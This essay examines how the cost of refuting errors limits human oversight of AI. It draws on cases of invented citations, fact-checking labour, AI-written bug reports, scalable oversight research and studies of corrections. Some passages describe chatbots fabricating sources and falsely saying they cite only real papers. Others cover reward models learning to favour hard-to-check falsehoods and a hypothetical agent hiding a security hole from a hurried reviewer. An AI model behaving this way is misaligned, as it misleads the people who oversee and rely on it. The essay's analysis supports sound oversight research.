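# The cost of refuting errors as a limit on human oversight of AI

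## What it means for an error to cost more to refute than to make

A false statement usually takes less work to make than to refute. People have long complained about this in politics and journalism, and it now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI systems write reports, code and arguments in large quantities and somebody has to find the mistakes in them. Human oversight of AI means that people, or tools they trust, judge what a system produces and decide whether to accept it. How well oversight can work depends on two costs. The generation cost is the time, money or computation spent on an output, right or wrong. The refutation cost is what it takes to find an error in the output, demonstrate it to whoever decides, and get the correction accepted and used.

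In January 2023, a claim that ChatGPT produced in seconds took a publishing consultant more than 20 minutes to check. In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, Davis (2023) recounted asking the chatbot whether tweets about a scientific article bring it more citations. It answered that a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science had found 9% more citations, on average, for articles that people tweeted about. Davis had followed this question since graduate school and had never heard of the supposed study. He searched the literature and the association's press releases for 20 minutes and found nothing, then asked an editor at *Science*, who did not know of it either.

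When Davis asked for the source, the chatbot withdrew the claim and apologised. A reader commented under the article that ChatGPT had given him references to papers that did not exist and, when he asked, had told him it only cites real ones. Neither the apology nor the denial is evidence of whether the original answer was correct.

Davis also knew at once which sentence to doubt, an advantage most readers lack. Suppose a report contains 20 figures, exactly one of them invented, and each takes six minutes to trace. A reader who knows that only one is invented and checks them in random order finds it after ten or eleven checks on average, which takes a little over an hour. A reader who doesn't know how many are false has to trace all 20, which takes two hours, most of it spent on correct figures.

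### Brandolini's law

The imbalance is usually called Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote on Twitter in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude (roughly ten times) more energy than producing it. He posted this after watching a television talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio.

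Brandolini did not measure the factor of ten. The newsletter *Brandolini's Law* treats the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and prefers a weaker form in which refutation "often" takes more effort. The ratio varies widely from case to case. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, once spent three days checking a pineapple importer's YouTube video about COVID-19 that he estimated had taken 15 minutes to make. With eight-hour days, that is a ratio of nearly a hundred. Mathematicians, however, refute most amateur proofs of famous conjectures in far less time than the amateurs spent writing them. Selection also skews the cases people remember toward stubborn falsehoods, because nobody bothers to refute the ones that convince no one. The adage is best read as a warning that the ratio can be large. A later section takes up the separate, more mathematical question of whether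 checking is easier than making in general.

### Three costs that come apart

"Refuting" covers three jobs, and any of them can be cheap while another is dear.

Finding an error takes almost no effort if the right person happens to be reading. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed books he did not recognise in a report that Deloitte had written for the Australian government. According to Graell (2025), in *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government*, he checked the references twice, then knocked on colleagues' doors to ask about the books attributed to them. Demonstrating the error was also easy, because he could ask the supposed authors directly. The consequences came more slowly. Rudge was reading the report in early August, and Graell's account of the repayment appeared at the end of October.

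Librarians more often suspect immediately that a reference is fake but cannot prove it. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that it is much harder for her staff to show that a unique record does not exist. A published book should appear in some catalogue, but a single letter in an archive may never have been catalogued. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, also told WKAR (2026) that she cannot definitively prove that a reference is imaginary.

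Statistics can be similarly hard to refute. The blog post *Check Your F**cking Sources, People!* traces a claim that reviewers catch 87% of defects in small code changes and 28% in very large ones. The link beside the claim led to an article, which linked to a second article that did not mention the study the numbers supposedly came from. The study was easy to find with a search engine, but someone had to read it to establish that neither number was there. The blogger's conclusion that an AI had invented them is an inference.

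Sometimes the relevant documents are not enough to show whether a claim is wrong. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series by GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, examined an October 2025 KPMG report that credits "KPMG research" with the finding that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, gives 71%, and the previous year's gives 64%. Anyone with the report and the survey can spot the mismatch in a minute, but only KPMG can settle whether the 55% is an error, because it may come from another KPMG study. GPTZero acknowledges that there may be a plausible explanation.

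An earlier instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined a report on loyalty schemes by the accounting firm EY. The report's summary puts the worldwide market in loyalty points at $200 billion, with 30–50% of points unused. Ten pages in, the report gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would require a market of at least $400 billion. Arithmetic is enough to show that the two claims conflict, but finding out what was wrong took more work. GPTZero traced the second claim to a blog post on a financial technology site. The post cites a McKinsey report that does not exist, but the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy" appears in a real *Forbes* article from 2020. Showing that a source is fake therefore does not settle whether the number is false, and a reader still knows little about the size of the market.

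After an error is refuted, people still have to accept the correction. Falls suggested that people do not seem to believe librarians who explain that a record does not exist, and Gizmodo noted that other outlets had reported the same trend. Correcting an error also takes more work once it has been copied. A *Canberra Times* article that drew on the EY report ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers, and a correction from EY would not automatically reach their readers. Even readers who see a correction may go on relying on the original claim, as the section on corrections describes.

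Accepting an error can also take less effort than refuting it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied "deep research" reports, which are long surveys of technical literature that AI agents compile by searching the web. The researchers recruited PhD students with publications in the field of each report to judge selected claims. Some of these claims were hidden tests whose correct answers the researchers already knew, and about four in five of the tests contained a planted error. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

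The researchers then showed the students an AI checker's verdict and evidence on each claim and let them revise their answers. When a student had been wrong and the checker was right, the student accepted the correction four times out of five, and students who had been right held firm about as often when the checker was wrong. After three rounds with successively stronger checkers, accuracy was 90.9%. The students were quite willing to change their minds when shown the evidence, but finding it themselves would have taken too much effort.

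### One expensive error, or too many cheap ones

Brandolini's law compares the effort of refuting a single error with the effort of making it. Oversight can also fail simply because there is too much to check.

A team with 30 hours of reviewing time a day can check 180 outputs if each takes ten minutes. If the AI system it oversees produces 180 outputs a day, the team can check them all, but if the system produces 1,800, the team can check only a tenth. The outputs are no harder to check in the second case, and each may even take longer to generate than to check, such as an hour rather than ten minutes. The team falls behind because the system can run many copies of itself at once. Conversely, even when an error takes far longer to refute than to make, it does little harm if such errors are rare and conspicuous, which is why Davis could spare his 20 minutes.

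In practice the two problems occur together. The Library of Virginia estimates that chatbots now generate 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Its staff could look into any one of these, but the library limits the time it spends on verification. Huang and colleagues found that a deep research report can contain hundreds of claims and that a difficult claim can take hours to check. Checking the 944 claims in their benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, a report with 300 claims would take 127 hours, over three working weeks. Because checking every claim was not feasible, the researchers selected important and risky ones, and the experts went over many of them more than once. The estimate is therefore probably high for an ordinary report.

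This difference affects which remedy to choose. Simpler demonstrations, such as a link to the exact passage that supports a claim, reduce the effort each check takes. Reviewers who check only a sample still spend the same effort on each check, and they accept that they will not see everything.

### How human ratings train a model

Checking does more than filter finished work, because developers also use people's judgements to shape the systems themselves. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable without making it particularly helpful. The model then writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. From many thousands of such comparisons the developers train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual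 formula connects the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and if A scores two points higher, it predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. There is usually a penalty for changing the language model too much from its starting version.

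In this procedure, an answer's accuracy affects training only through the raters' judgements. If an invented statistic makes an answer look well informed and would take an hour to disprove, a rater with five minutes may well prefer that answer, and the reward model then learns to score such answers highly. A rater's mistake can therefore do more damage than that of someone reading a finished report, because if other raters share it, the model learns to produce more errors of the same kind. Developers also train on tasks that a program can grade, such as code that must pass tests, so training relies on human judgement mainly where no such grader exists.

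### Oversight per hour of human time

Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. That definition brings to mind an AI whose actions no human could understand, however long they looked. In a more ordinary case, which some researchers argue is more central, a person could understand any one of the AI's actions given enough time, but the AI takes so many that nobody has time to examine them all.

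Suppose an AI agent submits a fix for a bug in a large program. A reviewer with a week to study the surrounding code, the tests and the record of everything the agent did would probably notice a deliberately planted security hole, but a reviewer with 15 minutes might not. The project has to decide how much human time to spend reviewing each action, and that determines how subtle a problem reviewers can catch. On this view, a method of oversight is good if it yields more accurate judgements for the same human time, or equally accurate ones for less. Speed matters separately, since the agent may have to wait for the reviewer's verdict.

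The argument is strongest for systems not far above human ability. With much more capable systems, some actions might be so subtle that reviewing one would exhaust the project's entire budget, leaving no practical difference between "too expensive to check" and "impossible to check". The argument also depends on how many judgements training needs. If more capable models learn more from each rating, developers could buy fewer ratings and spend much more on each. That would make the volume of judgements easier to manage during training, but not once the system is deployed.

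The 2022 experiment fits the cost interpretation fairly well. Participants had limited time to answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. They could consult an AI chat assistant that was often wrong. With the assistant, they did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant alone. The reading test was hard largely because of the time limit.

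The study by Huang and colleagues allows a rough comparison of unaided judging and auditing by the time each took. Unaided judging took 65.5% of the experts' time and reached 60.8% accuracy. The three rounds of auditing took the other 34.5% and raised accuracy by 30 points. Part of that gain could come from looking twice, but the first audit round gives little sign of this. In that round, when the expert and the checker had both been wrong, no expert reached the right answer on the second look.

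### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker, human or automatic, can accept a wrong output (a false approval) or report an error where there is none (a false alarm). A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a checker makes each mistake, as can be seen in the automatic checkers that Huang and colleagues compared. SAFE splits a text into single facts and looks for support in search-engine snippets. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the researchers adapted for checking. DeepFact-Eval, which they built themselves, reads documents in more detail.

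| Checker | Supported claims it rejected (false alarms) | Share of its approvals that were false | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 59.4% | 23.7% | 55.9% |
| GPT-Researcher | 1.1% | 33.3% | 69.1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 11.8% | 14.3% | 83.4% |

SAFE tends to reject a claim when its search finds nothing. GPT-Researcher approves nearly all sound claims, but also many that are merely on the right topic. The shares in the middle column depend on how many bad claims the test set contains. This one includes 120 planted errors, so the same checkers would show lower shares on material with fewer errors. DeepFact-Eval also has an advantage because it was used to help revise the labels that the comparison relies on.

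Whether a false alarm or a false approval is worse depends on who bears the consequences. A false alarm takes up reviewing time, because someone has to investigate and dismiss it, and a checker that raises too many uses up the hours it was supposed to save. GPTZero accepts false alarms from its tool, which flags any citation it cannot verify online and, by the company's count, catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. A false approval creates no extra work for the reviewer at the time, but it later harms whoever relies on the output, and in training it rewards the model for the error.

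## What it costs people to find and publish a refutation

Professional fact-checkers refute claims for a living, so their work gives some idea of how much time and effort a careful refutation takes. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) compared the rumours that circulated on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections with the fact-checks that followed. Fewer than half of the rumours were fact-checked, and the median delay was four days.

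### Rumours in the 2022 midterms

Wack and colleagues studied false, misleading or unsupported claims about the election that a group of academic organisations had documented as they appeared on social media between 5 September and 1 December 2022. After duplicates and claims that barely spread were removed, 135 distinct narratives remained, with over 1.8 million posts. Much other research on misinformation starts from fact-checkers' archives, which contain only the claims that somebody chose to check.

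For each rumour, two of the researchers separately searched Google for a fact-check and looked through the first ten results. An article counted only if it called itself a fact-check, dealt with that rumour and appeared after it. The site also had to have a good rating for neutrality and credibility from the service Media Bias/Fact Check. These criteria probably understate coverage somewhat, because a local newspaper could refute a rumour without using the term "fact-check".

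The search found 164 fact-checks, covering 63 of the 135 rumours (47%). How fast a rumour spread on its first day hardly predicted whether anyone would check it, but the type of claim did. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours that presented an odd-looking result as evidence of fraud, but only six of the 32 about somebody stopping people from voting. Evidence against a claim about vote totals is often easy to obtain, while a first-person story about a polling station is much harder to confirm or refute. Wack and colleagues think fact-checkers understandably favour claims they can easily show to be false.

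The four-day figure is the median time from a narrative's first post to its first fact-check. For 32% of the narratives that fact-checkers covered, it took more than a week. The median fact-check came three days after activity had peaked, when 79% of the posts were already out. Other measurements make fact-checkers look faster. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) found that the first fact-check arrived, on average, when a claim had received 35% of its eventual attention in a given country. Hoaxy, an early project that tracked hoaxes and fact-checks on Twitter, found an average lag of 13 hours, according to Hoffman's *Government Surveillance Program Finds It Takes 13 Hours to Fact Check Twitter*. These studies used different collections of claims and measured different things, so their results don't contradict one another, but they do show that the typical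 delay isn't always four days.

The delay is also a poor measure of labour. A refutation published four days after a rumour started might have taken one day's work, because nobody had noticed the rumour for the first three days.

Few of the people who spread the rumours passed on the fact-checks. Of the posts about the 63 narratives, 12,510 (1.2%) linked to a fact-check and 1,045,373 did not. The researchers estimated users' political leanings from the accounts they reposted. Right-leaning users wrote 74% of the posts about right-leaning rumours but only 10% of the posts that linked to fact-checks of them. Left-leaning users wrote 80% of those fact-check posts, some of them in reply to right-leaning users. The count leaves out people who corrected a rumour in their own words or read a fact-check without sharing it, and it covers only one platform in one country. Still, publishing a refutation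 evidently did not get it to most of the people discussing the rumour.

### Where the hours go

Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight people in late 2021 for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*. Some worked at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and the others at a large British news organisation. The interviewees didn't time their work, but it is fairly clear from their accounts which parts are slow.

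Fact-checkers start the day by searching for claims to check. They look through trending topics and known sources of false claims, and try to trace viral posts to their first appearance. Full Fact also has software that picks out claims from the past day's British media, and reading its list takes about five minutes.

Choosing among the candidates takes longer. The news organisation's editors consider how far a claim has spread, how much harm it could do, and whether a fact-check would only give it more publicity. A data scientist at Full Fact said he had never tried to automate the choice, because a fact-checker had told him that every check involves hours of debate. Some of that debate is about what a claim means. When one writer stated that vaccines could not stop the coronavirus from spreading, the team first had to decide whether she meant that some vaccinated people still pass it on,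 which is true, or that vaccination makes no difference to the spread, which is false. Claims can also wait a long time, as when the news organisation had a piece on the drug ivermectin in preparation for months, until people began rushing out to buy it.

The fact-checker then has to find evidence. Checking a statement about the current inflation rate takes one look at an official table. Other claims require sifting many sources or finding an expert. The news organisation nearly always wants an expert, preferably several, so that the verdict doesn't appear to be its own. Finding one takes longer when the subject is new. When rumours about 5G masts began, a fact-checker spent a lot of time working out whom to ask. The fact-checker also has to vet the experts, since some groups with reassuring names turn out to be industry lobbies.

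Fact-checkers elsewhere report similar difficulties. Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020) draws on interviews with organisations in Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and the Americas. Africa Check's office in Senegal said that identifying the source of a claim is "50% of the work". Several organisations request official data under freedom-of-information laws, which delays the fact-check by months and sometimes produces nothing.

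Somebody then has to check the fact-check. At Full Fact the reviewer reconstructs all the evidence, which one fact-checker said is almost as much work as the writer did. If the writer spent six hours, the organisation has spent about twelve before anyone else reads the piece. At least three people must read every article, and eight or ten may work on a complicated one. Other organisations have up to six layers of editing, or require four editors to approve a draft. They are this careful because critics can easily use a published error to attack a fact-checker.

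Much of the work of refuting an error comes after someone has found it. One Full Fact writer heard a television presenter say that 90% of people in hospital with COVID-19 were unvaccinated. He had recently written about the subject and knew immediately that the figure was wrong (it was about 36%), but he still had to write an article with evidence that would convince people who didn't take his word for it.

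Fact-checking organisations also have costs beyond those of producing individual articles. For *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 teams. Besides writers and editors, they found investigators who follow whole disinformation campaigns, social media managers who distribute the articles, and advocates who press governments to publish better statistics.

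### How much fact-checkers can get through

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), an annual count by the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, reports 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. During 2025, ten projects started and more than 30 stopped. The losses follow cuts in funding, including Meta's decision to end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

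Output per project is harder to establish. The previous year's census counted 443 projects and, for the first five months of 2025, about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines recognise fact-checks. That is about 86 articles per project, or four a week. Not every organisation uses the tag, so the true figure is probably higher.

Most of these organisations are small. In a survey of 141 of them for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, 74.5% had a budget below $500,000, and 38.3% had cut full-time staff during the year. If six people each work 40 hours a week and together publish four articles, each article takes 60 hours of staff time. This crude estimate is probably too high, because it misses untagged articles and includes time spent on other work, such as teaching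 media literacy. If the true figure were a third of that, each article would still take 20 hours.

Facebook's payments to fact-checkers give another rough measure of the cost. Full Fact earned $171,800 for checking Facebook posts between January and June 2019, according to Reuters' *Facebook fact-checker says company must share more data to fight misinformation* (2019). It published 96 fact-checks under the programme in that time, so Facebook paid an average of about $1,790 for each. The work itself may have cost Full Fact more or less than that.

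Worldwide, 38,000 articles in five months is about 250 a day. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, estimates that fact-checkers face hundreds of thousands of false claims a day. The figure is loose, and many of the claims presumably repeat one another, but if there were 100,000 a day, fact-checkers would be answering one in 400. Cunliffe-Jones proposes that they choose claims by likely harm, which depends on whether a claim leaves people with a substantially false belief, whether enough people believe it, and whether those people are able and inclined to act on it. Fact-checkers have to do some of the work of answering these questions before they know whether a claim is worth checking.

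### False reports of security flaws

Software maintainers face the same problem when strangers report security flaws that do not exist. For example, the curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, had a bug bounty that paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. During 2025, the project received a growing number of worthless reports written with AI.

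Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, described how much time the project's security team spends on reports in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Three or four of the team's seven members work on each report, for at least half an hour and sometimes up to three hours each, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. These figures are based on Stenberg's estimates, not a time log. He works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for it, so one bad report can take up all their curl time for that week.

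Stenberg first tried to deter the senders. According to a report on his talk by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a form on which people had to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, they stopped admitting it. Banning them failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public ridicule helped only a little. In February 2026 the project shut down the bounty.

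Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports had not been a problem since March, although almost every report now involves AI. The number of reports doubled, and about 15–16% describe a confirmed vulnerability, which means six or seven reports for each confirmed flaw. If each report still takes as long as Stenberg estimated in 2025, the team spends between 9 and 80 hours per flaw. Some of the unconfirmed reports may describe ordinary bugs worth fixing, so not all of this time is wasted. But better reports have not lightened the maintainers' workload, because there are more of them and each needs serious attention.

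It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing the cash reward and how much from better AI models, since both happened at around the same time.

### Refereeing AI-written mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

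The problems in those seventeen manuscripts came to light quickly, and they are little guide to how many remain. A mathematician who spent only one working day on each of the roughly 360 unverified manuscripts would need more than a year and a half to check them all, at 220 working days a year. A day is not much time to check a research paper outside one's own speciality.

Producing a mathematical argument is not always quick. Liu gives running times for several AI systems that alternate between writing proofs and checking them. Rethlas took 44 minutes to prove a result about algebraic groups, Pharos took 20 hours to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, and Danus needed about five days for a problem in combinatorics. A company can buy more of this computer time, but it is much harder to get more time from people who can referee the results.

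Some results are easy to check however long they took to find. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, others verified it with a proof assistant within a day, because he had given an explicit formula they could compute with. By contrast, a group of nine mathematicians verified and explained an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane.

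### Is the ratio really ten to one?

Brandolini's law is about the ratio between the effort needed to refute a falsehood and the effort needed to make it, so testing the law requires measuring both. The cases so far rarely include both measurements.

| Output | Cost of making it | Cost of refuting or checking it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's claim about tweets and citations | Seconds | More than 20 minutes | Davis's account |
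| Pineapple importer's video about COVID-19 | About 15 minutes | Three days | Yates's account; making time estimated |
| Security report to curl | Not measured | 1.5–12 person-hours | Stenberg's estimate |
| Facebook post that Full Fact checked | Not measured | About $1,790 | Facebook's payment divided by number of fact-checks |

In the first two rows, refuting a claim took far more than ten times as long as making it, but both are anecdotes that people told because they were striking. None of the larger studies here tests the factor of ten. Wack and colleagues recorded when rumours and fact-checks appeared, but not how long anyone had worked on them. NYU Tandon's *True or false* summarises interviews with 21 fact-checkers in 19 countries, from which researchers concluded that people generate misinformation much faster than fact-checkers can check it. That conclusion compares total output,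 not the effort each claim takes. To test the factor properly, researchers would need to draw false claims at random and time both the people who made them and the people who refuted them.

Random selection matters because people mostly remember the errors that took a lot of work to refute, and many others may take only seconds to dismiss. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), which timed volunteers as they checked claims, gives some support to this. The times fell into two clusters, probably because common sense is enough for some claims and others need a detailed investigation. A report of a shark swimming on a motorway in Houston was among the quick ones. The volunteers were less thorough than professionals, though, so some of their speed came from skipping details that a professional would have looked up.

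The midterm study suggests that selection can also work in the opposite direction, since fact-checkers answered the easily debunked rumours about odd results but left most of those about voter suppression unanswered. If that pattern is general, the effort spent on published fact-checks understates the effort needed to refute everything, because the hardest cases never get a published fact-check. The evidence comes from one election and two fairly small groups of rumours.

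Even if most errors are quick to refute, refuting all of them can take a long time. Suppose nine errors out of ten take one minute each and the tenth takes ten hours. The average is then about an hour, and the hard case accounts for more than 98% of the total time. An overseer could save nearly all of that time by skipping the hard cases, but would leave those errors in place. They would also have to recognise a hard case before starting on it, and the volunteers in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* were poor judges of how difficult a claim was to check.

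## What a correction changes and how long the change lasts

A correction usually changes what its readers believe, at least partly. But they often keep using the false claim when they reason about the subject, even if they can repeat the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Some of the belief also returns over the following weeks as people forget the correction. For a lasting change, a fact-checker may therefore have to do more than point out the error and may have to return to it later, which adds to the work of refuting it.

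### The warehouse fire

Much of the laboratory work on continued influence uses a short news story about a fire. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) gave 78 Americans a version that the psychologists Johnson and Seifert wrote in the 1990s. It consisted of 15 short messages about a warehouse fire. Each message stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and participants could not go back to earlier ones.

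The sixth message implied that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Thirty-two people then read unrelated news in message 13 about injured firefighters leaving hospital, so they never learned that the story about the paint was wrong. Another 21 read in message 13 that there had been no paint or gas cylinders. The remaining 25 read the same correction, followed by a message suggesting arson.

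The participants then answered six inference questions, such as why the fire had spread so quickly. These questions didn't mention paint or gas, so anyone who did was unprompted. Two coders gave a point for each answer that blamed the paint or the cylinders, for a maximum score of six. An answer about a gas cylinder exploding earned a point, but one about "a lot of flammable things" did not. Six factual questions tested memory for the rest of the story, and two more tested memory for the content of message 13. Researchers can use those last two to distinguish people who missed the correction from people who remembered it and still blamed the paint.

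Both groups that read the correction blamed the paint and gas significantly less often than the group that didn't. All three groups remembered the other facts about equally well. Earlier experiments had found that a correction works better if it also gives another cause, such as arson, but this experiment was too small to show whether the arson message helped.

Comparing corrected with uncorrected readers shows whether a correction has any effect. To find out whether it removes the error's influence completely, researchers also need a group that never read about the paint, because some people would suspect flammable liquids without any prompting. Connor Desai and Reimers had no such group in this experiment. In the studies they review that included one, corrected readers typically still blamed the paint more than people who had never read about it, and sometimes about as often as people who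 had read no correction.

### Why people go on using a corrected claim

One explanation is that people understand a story by building a mental model of what happened. In this model, the paint accounts for the explosions, the fumes and the speed of the fire, so removing it leaves all three without a cause. Many people seem to prefer a complete account that is partly false to a true but incomplete one. That would explain why corrections tend to work better when they supply another cause, although some of the false claim's influence often remains even then.

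The main rival explanation is that people remember both the claim and its retraction, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort. Familiarity makes this worse, because people process a statement more easily when they have encountered it before, and they tend to mistake that ease for truth. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which repeating false headlines made people believe them more later, even though the repeated headlines were labeled false.

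In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) designed an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that there was no evidence against the company. The claim and the retraction each came from either a journalist or a blogger. Half of the groups learned who each source was just before reading its statement, and the other half only afterwards.

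A source's credibility made a difference only to participants who knew the source beforehand. For them, a claim from a journalist persisted more than one from a blogger, and a retraction from a journalist did more to reduce the claim's influence. This result would be expected if credibility affects how readers build their mental model of a story. If it affected how they recall the story, it should have made a difference to every participant, since all of them knew the sources by the time they gave their final judgements.

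Hey and colleagues also asked questions during the story to measure how far each reader's mental model relied on the claim. These measurements fully accounted for the effect of the original source's credibility and partly accounted for the effect of the retraction source's credibility. The questions may have made readers think the story through more than they otherwise would, and some of the results fitted neither explanation. The experiment is still good evidence that much of the damage happens while people are reading, before they have had time to forget anything.

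Some people don't believe the correction. In an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky, participants read in a story that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and later read that they weren't. More than 40% of those who remembered this correction did not accept it, and they kept using the original detail about as often as people who saw no correction.

A false claim can also lead to conclusions that its retraction doesn't mention. A reader who believes that a company poisoned a river may become angry with it and decide that it should pay for the damage. Hearing later that there is no evidence of dumping doesn't directly address the anger. It is less certain whether such impressions outlast belief in the claim. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) describes the evidence on impressions of people as mixed, and suggests that this may be because a retracted accusation continues to affect an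 impression only if it fits with what else the reader knows about the person.

### How much a correction changes on average

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. Most meta-analyses of corrections report d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, about 69% of the people who read a correction believe the claim less than the average person who didn't read one. If d is 1.2, about 88% do.

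*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples totaling 6,878 people. The misinformation had a very large effect (d between 2.41 and 3.08). Corrections also had a large effect (1.14 to 1.33), but much of the misinformation's influence remained afterward (0.75 to 1.06). Corrections worked less well on people who had come up with their own reasons for believing the claim, which fits the mental-model explanation, since those people had built more reasoning around the claim.

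Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, covered 32 studies with 6,527 people. They also found that misinformation keeps some influence after a correction, but much less than the other team found. Their average correlation was −0.05, or a d of about 0.1. Such an average evidently depends a great deal on which experiments it includes and how the researchers measured the outcome.

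The conditions that help or hurt a correction are more useful to know than its average effect. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better if they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview and come from whoever originally spread the claim. They work less well if the claim came from a credible source, if people had heard it several times, or if the correction was delayed. The last two conditions are common outside the laboratory. For example, half of the fact-checks of American election rumours discussed in the previous section took four days or more to appear.

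### The analysis that found no average effect

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections on scientific subjects, such as vaccines and climate change. They reported in the abstract that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, not successful. They later fixed some coding mistakes. The corrected analysis covers 75 studies and 245 effects, and the average effect (d = 0.11) is not significantly different from zero.

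The 2023 analysis averaged numbers that should not be combined. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, explained the problem with a diet. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five has made five pounds of progress and has five still to go. Averaging +5 and −5 gives zero, which would wrongly imply that the diet had no effect. The 2023 analysis did something very similar with corrections.

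Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 30 out of 100 to begin with, at 70 after reading false evidence for it, and at 50 after a correction. The correction has removed 20 points of false belief and left 20 in place. Chan and Albarracín counted what a correction removed as positive and what it left as negative, then averaged the two. If P is the belief before the misinformation, M the belief after it and C the belief after the correction, the calculation is:

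average = [(M − C) − (C − P)] / 2 = (M + P) / 2 − C

This score is zero when the correction removes half of the false belief, putting C halfway between P and M. A correction with no effect would leave belief at 70 and score −20, and a perfect one would bring it back to 30 and score +20. Some readers misread a score of zero as meaning that corrections do nothing.

Simmons separated the two kinds of result in the corrected data. People believed the misinformation less after a correction (d = 0.48), but some of its influence persisted (d = −0.39). Those two numbers average about 0.05. The published 0.11 is slightly higher mainly because the data contain more results showing reduced belief. Simmons warned against citing even the separate averages, because the studies behind them differ so much and some of the effect sizes may be invalid. The separate averages are still enough to show that the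 null result came from combining effects in opposite directions.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the analysis. They estimated that 35% of the papers citing the analysis used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. For example, the 2024 review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites it as evidence that debunking has, on the whole, failed for subjects like climate change and COVID-19.

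Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the pooling. They had wanted as many results as possible because their main aim was to find out what makes corrections work better or worse. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both what a correction removed and what it left. They had also defined debunking as getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it, and had reported the effect of corrections separately in the body of their original paper. Their estimate of that effect was d = 0.39, slightly lower than Simmons's because they used a different statistical model.

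Their best argument is that some studies seem to be missing. Published results on how much corrections achieve include suspiciously few failures, and published results on persistence include suspiciously few cases in which little persisted. Researchers may leave results unpublished when they don't find what they were looking for. This gives a reason to suspect that 0.39 and 0.48 are both too high. The pooled results looked more balanced, which Chan and Albarracín took as a sign that pooling had dealt with the bias. But the gaps are on opposite sides, so they would partly hide each other in a combined plot even if all those studies were still missing.

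Chan and Albarracín also recounted the citing papers and found that six of the 52 repeated the null result, whereas Butler and colleagues had counted 18. Much of the difference depends on how the word "debunking" is read. For example, the recount excluded a paper that said debunking is "rarely effective at best", because that paper had referred to the debunking effect rather than the correction effect. An ordinary reader would miss this distinction and take the sentence to mean that corrections seldom work.

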